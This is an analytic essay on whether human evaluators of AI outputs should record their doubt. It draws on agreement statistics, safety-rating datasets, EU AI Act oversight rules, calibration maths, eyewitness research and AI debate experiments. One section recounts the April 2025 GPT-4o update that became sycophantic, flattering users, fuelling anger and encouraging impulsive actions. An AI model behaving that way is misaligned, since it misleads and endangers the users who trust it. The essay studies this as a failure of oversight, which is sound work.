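Reviewers seem to agree more when they answer narrower questions. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), annotators read conversations with AI companions and marked which of 49 specific signs of trouble, such as distress after a conflict, were present. The median agreement across signs was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. That median covers 36 signs, because alpha couldn't be calculated for the 13 that never appeared in the final data.

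In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether an AI's response was politically neutral and, if not, which way it leaned. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on direction, just below the 0.67 that the researchers required. A senior expert then settled the disagreements. As with the consensus meetings among Google's raters, the final label alone doesn't show which cases were difficult.

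Agreement in a single study can also look high or low depending on the measure. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of responses from eight models, and their agreement looked high by Gwet's AC2 but low by Krippendorff's alpha. In a hypothetical case where two reviewers each mark 5 of 100 responses as harmful and only one response is on both lists, they agree on 92 of the 100. Gwet's formula gives 0.91, but alpha is only about 0.16, because two people who each marked 5% of the responses at random would agree on about 90 of the 100.

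The lower figure is more informative for a safety review. The reviewers agree about harmless responses, which is easy when nearly all responses are harmless, but they disagree about eight of the nine that at least one of them found harmful. A developer who reports 92% agreement is giving an accurate figure that hides this disagreement.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After training together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm. Their overall agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.15. They disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD. The gap in disagreement between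 suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022) but small, at about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

Agreement was lowest on whether the AI had been clear enough about its own limits, with an alpha of −0.20, which is worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, this psychiatrist said they gave a high grade only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought it was enough for the AI to suggest professional help and not claim to be offering therapy.

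Neither reviewer seems to have been in doubt. If a developer averages their ratings, the reply gets a 3, and it looks as though both found it borderline. Here too, measuring disagreement is a poor substitute for asking each reviewer how sure they are.

Jafari and colleagues describe this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. I think that's only partly right. If a developer decided whether replies must include an explicit reminder and wrote that into the instructions, the two psychiatrists would probably agree much more often, though they might still disagree about whether the rule was good. The research included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common either view is in the profession.

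### Raters who could answer "unsure"

Some safety forms do let raters express doubt. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of it, 123 US raters judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings of each conversation.

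The form had 16 safety questions on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. Raters could answer each one "yes" (unsafe), "no" (safe) or "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues then combined each rater's answers into an overall rating. It was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" only if every answer was "no".

This rule is cautious, because one doubt is enough to stop a conversation from counting as safe. But it also drops some doubts. If a rater answers "yes" to one question, the overall rating is the same whether they were unsure about ten others or certain about everything. The dataset keeps the separate answers, so other researchers can recover those doubts.

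About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A developer who needs a yes or no has to count the "unsure" ratings as either safe or unsafe, so the share of unsafe ratings could be 33% or 39%.

Six percent is a low rate of "unsure" answers for a task on which people disagreed so much. In 34% of the conversations, the majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert whose label other experts had checked. In nearly all of these, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Perhaps most raters had a clear view but a different threshold for "unsafe" than the experts. They may also have avoided "unsure" because it felt like failing to do the job, or because a doubt that didn't change their answer didn't seem worth mentioning. A researcher could use the dataset to check whether "unsure" answers were more common in the conversations where the majority and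 the expert disagreed. If they were, the option would be helping to find mistakes even at 6%.

### Verdicts that change when people judge again

A rater can also give a firm answer without having a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the responses developers collect for RLHF aren't genuine preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can change almost at random when they're asked again months later.

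Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, some people had rated an identical exchange with a chatbot more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14, depending on what came to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive.

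The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are. Annotators with above-median consistency rated requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the rest did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were just random noise, it shouldn't push the ratings in one direction.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

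- Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings.
- Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%.
- Consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, because a person can make the same mistake every time.

Figures on how common inconsistency is also need careful reading. In PluriHarms, 36% of the comparisons between similar requests showed a difference of at least 15 points. But the researchers found that four of the seven pairs of requests differed in meaning, and that one request in each of those pairs should have been rated higher. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. That 17% is still a lot, because a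 30-point difference can easily turn "harmless" into "harmful".

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the annotators' inconsistencies, because they remained among people who passed attention checks and depended on the content and wording. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

None of this shows whether the annotators felt unsure. The person who rated the greeting at 10, 50 and 100 might have had no idea what to put, or might have found each rating obvious at the time. In the second case, asking how confident they were would not have exposed the inconsistency, which showed up only because the question was repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a few items as a check that takes little effort, and a red team could do this with its reviewers without changing the form.

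### The release of a GPT-4o update in April 2025

In the cases so far, the label did not record the reviewer's doubt. Sometimes decision-makers hear about the doubt and go ahead anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented example, an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that day, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its explanation on 2 May.

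Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results with the old version's, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

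OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The people deciding knew about the testers' doubt but judged that other evidence outweighed it. Asking testers on their form how confident they were might have made the doubt more precise, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how much weight to give it.

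The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Experienced testers may often feel that a new version is slightly off, if only because it differs from the one they know. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that testers report unease about 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would report unease about 8 flawed ones and 27 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have a 23% chance of a serious flaw. If they were uneasy about 80% of sound updates too, their unease would carry no information, and the chance would stay at 10%.

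Good results from users would normally make a flaw less likely. If 90% of sound updates did well in A/B tests but only 30% of flawed ones did, a good result would reduce the 23% to about 9%, and launching might be reasonable. But sycophancy can get good results because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this update. If a sycophantic model does as well in A/B tests as a sound one, a good result is no evidence either way, and the chance of sycophancy stays at the 23% implied by the testers' unease.

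I think the real mistake was that OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the evidence that outweighed the testers' doubt couldn't have shown what was bothering them. The testers couldn't say exactly what that was, which made it harder to look for. A specific complaint, such as "It agrees with me too much", would have suggested an obvious test.

Even a 23% chance of a flaw wouldn't settle whether to launch, because the approval threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Waiting a week for more tests would have had little downside. But OpenAI could undo the release within days, which limits the harm from launching a flawed model, though not for anyone who acted on the model's encouragement before then.

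One case can't show how often testers' unease is right. OpenAI says it had released five major updates focused on GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it doesn't say how testers felt about the others. If they were uneasy about all of them and only one turned out badly, their unease would be much weaker evidence of a problem. The company also wrote its account after it knew the update had gone wrong, and in hindsight a vague remark can easily look like a warning.

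OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. This would apply even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
- It would add evaluations for sycophancy and improve its other tests.
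- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise addresses the problem most directly, because it allows an unexplained doubt to stop a release. But OpenAI made it within days of the rollback, so its account can only show what the company intended. A launch that OpenAI delayed because testers felt uneasy would be evidence that the promise had made a difference, ideally with an explanation of what the company then found. A count of the times testers were uneasy and nothing was wrong would be just as useful, because it would show how reliable a warning their unease is.

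### What the EU AI Act asks of the person who signs off

When a person signs off an AI system's output while the system is in use, the law may apply to the record of that decision. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include some that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The most relevant articles here are Article 14 on human oversight, Article 12 on logs, and Article 26 on the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system.

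Under Article 14, overseers must be able to override an output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system altogether. The text, as published by the European Commission, doesn't require them to name a fault first. Under this article, a recruiter who feels uneasy about a ranking can set it aside even if she can't explain why, though her employer may expect a reason.

The article requires less on automation bias. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, only has to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. An overseer can also know all about automation bias and still approve a wrong output, because that knowledge doesn't tell her which output is wrong.

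Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to competent people, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. None of the three articles requires anyone to record how confident the overseer was.

Suppose a system ranks a job applicant near the bottom of a list. The recruiter feels this is wrong but can't see why, and confirms the ranking. The log might contain the application, the ranking, the time and her confirmation. If the applicant later complains, an investigator could see that a person had checked the ranking, but not that she had doubted it. A record of her doubt could help the applicant, so the employer has some reason not to ask for one.

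Even stricter advice on proving compliance doesn't cover reviewers who approve something despite their doubts. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't evidence of oversight. It wants companies to be able to show who the reviewer was, what they had the authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These records would be useful, but they focus on cases in which somebody noticed a problem.

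The rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches has a similar gap. For these systems, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the result, but not to record how sure they were. If both were only 60% sure, the log would still show two confirmations. Suppose that each person would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% of false matches. If the same strong resemblance fools both of them every time, both will confirm 30%, and the second check adds nothing. The rule requires them to verify the match separately, which should stop one from simply following the other, but the same photograph can still mislead them both.

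None of these three articles applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The December 2027 deadline covers high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts or medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

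The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline. The remaining standards could still give more detail on what a record of human oversight should contain.

Until then, the closest thing to a duty is a general one about AI literacy. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. A company could use AI literacy training to teach people what to do when an output feels wrong, but the law doesn't require it to. The oversight rules also don't cover raters like Dana, because they apply to high-risk systems in use, and her work comes earlier, when a developer is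 still deciding how a model should behave.

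## Would recording doubt improve the judgments?

A confidence question is easy to add to a rating form or an approval log, but the answers are useful only if evaluators tend to be less confident about the verdicts they get wrong.

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each judge 100 outputs and get 70 verdicts right. Ann says she is 70% sure every time. Ben says he is 90% sure of 50 verdicts, and 45 of those are right. He says he is 50% sure of the other 50, and 25 of those are right. Cara's results are the same as Ben's, but she says 99% where he says 90%, and 95% where he says 50%.

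Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are correct. Ann and Ben are perfectly calibrated, while Cara is badly overconfident. Resolution is how well confidence separates correct judgments from wrong ones. Ann has none, because she gives every verdict the same confidence rating. Ben and Cara have equally good resolution.

If a developer can afford to recheck 50 of each person's verdicts, it makes sense to start with the least confident ones:

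| | Calibration | Resolution | Errors found in 50 rechecks | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Perfect | None | About 15 of 30 | 0.21 |
| Ben | Perfect | Good | 25 of 30 | 0.17 |
| Cara | Poor | Good | 25 of 30 | 0.28 |

The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score has three parts:

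Brier score = calibration error + a(1 − a) − resolution

where a is the share of correct verdicts. For all three raters, a(1 − a) is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Ben's resolution takes off 0.04. Cara's does too, but her calibration error adds about 0.105.

Cara has the worst score, yet her doubts are as useful as Ben's for finding errors. A developer who has checked some of her verdicts can also correct her calibration by treating her "95%" as 50%, though no similar correction would work for Ann.

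Resolution can even make up for lower accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) models a person who takes advice from an AI. In this model, a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. The model makes the generous assumption that the person's own confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### A vote that takes account of confidence

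Suppose five raters judge one output. Three approve it with 55% confidence, and two reject it with 90% confidence. A majority vote approves the output.

To include their confidence, we can turn each rating into odds. Someone who is 55% sure that the output is right gives odds of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22 to 1. Someone who is 90% sure that it's wrong gives odds of 9 to 1. If the raters are calibrated, judge independently and start from even odds, the odds multiply:

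(9 × 9) / (1.22 × 1.22 × 1.22) ≈ 44

The odds that the output is wrong are therefore 44 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Adding log-odds gives the same result, because 4.39 for rejection minus 0.60 for approval is 3.79, and e^3.79 is about 44.

This conclusion holds even if raters are quite overconfident. If those who say they are 90% sure are right only 70% of the time, the odds still favour rejection by 3 to 1. The odds would favour the majority only if those raters were right less than about 57% of the time.

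Dependence between the raters is a bigger problem. If the two who reject the output both relied on the same web page, they provide little more evidence than one person, and the odds drop to about 5 to 1. And if whatever made the raters confident is misleading, the calculation can give the wrong verdict. Suppose five raters see Dana's two answers. Three feel uneasy about "18 cents" and choose B with 55% confidence. The other two notice nothing wrong, prefer the tidy paragraph, and choose A with 90% confidence. The majority chooses the answer with the correct figure, but weighting the votes by confidence favours the wrong one by 44 to 1.

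### When the more confident person is the worse guide

Koriat (2012) tested how often this happens in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* People answered questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired them on paper, without letting them talk, and took the more confident person's answer to each question. Koriat also adjusted the ratings so that habitually confident people's answers weren't always chosen.

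In one study, Koriat asked people to judge which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included many pairs that most people get wrong.

| Share of answers that were right | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions most people got right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Questions most people got wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

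Koriat's explanation is that people draw on much the same cues and feel confident when the cues that come to mind agree. Their confidence therefore depends on how popular an answer is, whether or not it's correct. If two people have to choose between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) develops this into the "amplification hypothesis", that relying on the more confident person strengthens whichever way the majority leans.

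On these figures, taking the more confident answer beats relying on the better member if fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading. A simple majority also does badly on misleading questions. If three people each have a 26% chance of being right and err independently, their majority will be right only 17% of the time. Misleading questions are therefore a reason to distrust votes in general, whether or not they are weighted by confidence.

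It would help to know which questions are misleading. After Koriat's 2012 results, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether any cues could identify them in advance, the British Psychological Society reported. A developer could make some progress by mixing in outputs with known errors, then checking for each type of error whether confident raters were right more often than unsure ones.

Koriat also had people judge the lines and shapes twice, a week apart. On ordinary questions, taking the more confident of a person's two answers raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.5%. The two answers had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 for answers from two different people, so a second opinion is worth more if it comes from somebody else.

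### What courts have learned from eyewitnesses

Psychologists have studied recorded doubt most thoroughly in eyewitnesses. In a police line-up, a witness sees one suspect among at least five people known to be innocent, and either picks someone or says the culprit isn't there.

*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) combined 15 experiments in which people watched a mock crime, saw a line-up designed to be fair, and rated their confidence within five minutes. Witnesses who identified the suspect were right 63.7% of the time when their confidence was 0–20%, and 97.1% of the time when it was 90–100%.

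These figures depend on how often the suspect is guilty, which is usually half the time in such experiments. If only a quarter of suspects were guilty, the same evidence would imply accuracy of about 37% at low confidence and 92% at high confidence. A developer whose AI is rarely wrong would similarly have to adjust for its error rate.

In three older experiments that Wixted and Wells reanalysed, eyewitness accuracy was 61% at the lowest level of confidence and 97% at the highest, although the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.37. Low correlations like this were largely why many courts had come to treat confidence as nearly worthless. But a modest correlation doesn't rule out using recorded doubt to choose which verdicts to recheck.

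The timing of a question about confidence matters a great deal. Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, looked at a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before she said of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police in effect told her she had done well, and her confidence grew. At the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells argue that the legal system made the key mistake by ignoring her initial doubt. For a person evaluating AI output, the equivalent precaution is to record her confidence with her verdict, before she hears what anyone else decided.

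Even immediate confidence is less reliable when the line-up is unfair. In one experiment, the innocent suspect's photo was a slightly altered picture of the culprit, and witnesses who identified a suspect with high confidence were right only about 70% of the time. Evaluators' confidence may also be less reliable when a wrong AI answer looks just like a good one.

In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) think some researchers have oversold high confidence as a sign that a witness is right. They object in particular to the claim that witnesses in wrongful convictions were nearly always unsure at first. Garrett had obtained the records of 161 trials in which a witness misidentified someone whom DNA later cleared. In 34 of them, witnesses testified that they had been uncertain at the start. But only four cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure,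 so nobody knows how confident most of the witnesses were at first. Berkowitz and colleagues also cite research in which people who are bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

Both sides agree that a witness's low confidence at the first identification is a warning sign, but they disagree about how much high confidence can prove. If AI evaluators are like witnesses in this respect, a low confidence rating is a good reason to recheck a verdict, but a high rating is a weaker reason to leave it alone.

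Doubt could be least informative for approvals, the verdicts that matter most here. Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, found that confidence was less closely related to accuracy when witnesses decided that the culprit wasn't there. In their first main experiment, accuracy ranged from 64% to 96% across confidence levels when people identified a suspect, but only from 77% to 92% when they didn't. An evaluator who approves an output is in a loosely similar position to the second group, because she is reporting that she looked for an error and didn't find one.

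### Tests with AI

Some of the best evidence about AI evaluators comes from experiments on debate, in which two AIs or two people argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports Brier scores for people's confidence before and after they heard the arguments. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with a single adviser. The judges would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so a developer who took their ratings after hearing a single adviser at face value would have been better off without them. Most evaluators who approve or reject one AI answer are in a position closer to hearing a single adviser than to hearing a debate.

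In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges' final confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points when people did the debating. When judges reported 90–100% confidence, they were overconfident in every condition. A developer who pools ratings also has to assume that one judge's 80% means roughly the same as another's. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that calibration varied less among 21 human judges in debate than in consultancy.

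In a larger test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more reliable. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The best group method was a vote that counted some judges more than others, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains include the effect of the debate itself, so they don't show how much the weighting added.

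Carro and colleagues also tried panels that discussed their answers. In panels with little diversity, minority members were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one, even when those who were right had been more confident beforehand. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

Other researchers have used an AI's confidence to decide whether the AI or people should give the final verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI judged whether statements were factually correct, and human raters' majority verdict replaced the AI's whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the 280 examples that went to people, they were right 71.3% of the time, while the AI would have been right 60.5% of the time.

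In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had much less success with a wider range of tasks, including answering questions about long texts and detecting deception. Dividing the work by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The researchers had already corrected its calibration, but as with Ann, that couldn't improve its resolution. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have reached only about 78%.

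These two experiments mainly test whether an AI's doubt is useful. They don't show whether people who approve a wrong AI output are less confident than people who approve a correct one.

### Ratings, skips, comments and response times

The simplest way to record doubt is to ask people for a probability. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tried this in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, using small, blurry photographs of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and trucks. They asked 248 people for the most likely label and its probability, a second label if they had one in mind, and any labels that were definitely wrong. Each image got about six of these soft labels. An AI trained on them performed about as well as one trained on single-choice labels from 51 people per image.

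With the extra questions, a detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds, while a single choice took 1.8. Six detailed answers therefore took about 192 seconds per image, compared with 92 for 51 single choices, and Collins and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their method is worth the extra time.

A shorter form might be practical. Collins and colleagues estimate that six people could give just their top label and its probability in about 77 seconds. Training on those answers worked nearly as well as training on fuller ones. The extra time also matters less when the judgment itself is slow. Giving one more number would take about six seconds, less than 1% of a 15-minute rating task.

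It's harder to say how much the probabilities themselves contributed. An AI trained only on people's top two labels, with equal weight on each, did almost as well as one also trained on the probabilities. The interface asked people to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so their probabilities may partly reflect how much they expected others to disagree rather than their own doubt.

A skip button is quicker to use than a confidence rating, but it records doubt only when a person's confidence is below their threshold for answering. Dana, who was 65% confident, would probably have answered. A rating would have recorded her doubt. But asking for a rating may make people skip less, as it seemed to in the experiments on film questions.

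Evaluators can use a comment to show where their doubt lies. If Dana had written "18 cents looks low", a reviewer could have settled it in ten seconds, whereas "65%" could reflect doubt about anything in either answer. But comments take longer to write and are hard to compare. Arndorfer and Charman (2022) note in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method* that advice on recording eyewitness confidence has moved from witnesses' own words to scales. Evaluators might do best with a quick rating and the option to highlight a doubtful sentence without explaining what is wrong with it.

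Response time can be recorded without asking anyone an extra question. Witnesses who identify someone quickly are more often right. But in the experiment by Carlson and colleagues, accuracy ranged only from 78% to 91% across response times, a much narrower range than across confidence levels. When people rejected the line-up, accuracy barely changed with response time (83% to 87%).

There is no standard cut-off for a slow response either. *Eyewitness identification accuracy and response latency* (2006) showed that the best cut-off depends on the conditions. According to Carlson and colleagues, it was 13 seconds when witnesses saw the line-up immediately and 36 seconds after a 15-minute delay. For AI outputs, it would presumably also depend on their length and difficulty. In a study by Beck and colleagues, where workers checked emissions figures, response times didn't distinguish right verdicts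 from wrong ones, so timing evaluators is at best a supplement to asking them about their doubts.

### Paying people to be candid

Evaluators may hide their doubts if doubt costs them money, as it did for the programmers whom Wen and colleagues paid more for claiming certainty. The Brier score offers a way round this. Suppose a developer later checks a verdict and pays the rater a bonus of 1 − (q − y)² dollars. If her true confidence is p and she reports q, her expected bonus is

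1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

A rater can't change p(1 − p) by misreporting, so she does best when her reported confidence q equals her actual confidence p. If she is 70% sure but claims to be certain, she loses an average of 9 cents more than if she had said 70%. If she says 80%, she loses only 1 cent more, so the rule discourages large exaggerations much more than small ones.

It also rewards effort only slightly. Someone who reads nothing, picks at random and reports 50% confidence earns 75 cents every time, while someone who works hard enough to be 80% sure earns 84 cents on average. The developer could subtract 75 cents from each payment and multiply what remains to reward effort more, but confident mistakes would then reduce the rater's pay.

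Skip buttons raise a similar problem. Suppose a right verdict pays $1, a wrong one pays nothing and a skip pays 70 cents. A rater who wants to maximise her earnings will skip whenever she is less than 70% sure, so the developer can set her threshold by changing the payment for skipping. But if reading the task would make her 80% sure and she values the effort at 20 cents, answering is worth only 60 cents to her, and she will skip without reading. A developer could mistake these skips for real doubt.

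Both schemes need a correct answer to compare the rater's verdict with, and many preference labels don't have one. Using the majority's choice instead would pay raters to predict what other people like, such as the tidier answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring whether raters are consistent with themselves, and analyses ways to tie pay to the result. In its model, a rater either judges carefully or picks at random. Checking consistency can expose random clicking, but not a mistake that a rater makes every time.

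Weighting votes by confidence gives raters an incentive to exaggerate, because more confident votes count for more. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Hao and Duan in which annotators misreport their probabilities to get the result they want. Under the log-odds rule, one person who claims to be 99% sure outweighs 22 people who disagree and say they are 55% sure. A developer could limit this by capping each person's weight, or by using the confidence ratings only to decide what to recheck.

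### Ratings that follow the choice

Even an honest rating may not describe what a person experienced. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, which reports two experiments with 204 people in the final analysis. Participants saw a line, judged whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line, and rated their confidence as high or low. On other trials, they adjusted a new line until it matched the one they had just seen, so the researchers could separately measure how long it had looked.

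Some participants lost five points for wrongly answering "long" and one point for wrongly answering "short", or the reverse. They chose the answer with the smaller penalty more often. The lengths they reproduced didn't change, so the lines apparently looked the same to them. But their confidence shifted in the same direction as their choices, even though the penalties gave no information about which answer was right.

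The researchers saw the same pattern when they made one answer three times as common as the other. That shift in confidence is easier to defend, because the common answer is more likely to be correct. By contrast, an optical illusion that made lines look longer or shorter changed people's choices, their confidence and the lengths they reproduced.

In the first experiment, people gave their choice and their confidence with a single key press, so one might have influenced the other. In the second, they chose first and rated their confidence afterwards, and the payoffs still affected the ratings. The payoffs affected confidence less than they affected choices, so the ratings didn't just repeat the choices.

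Judging a line for half a second is very different from judging a page of text, and participants could report only high or low confidence. But the result suggests that if a company discourages its evaluators from rejecting outputs, they might approve more of them and report more confidence in those approvals, even if the outputs seem no better to them than before.
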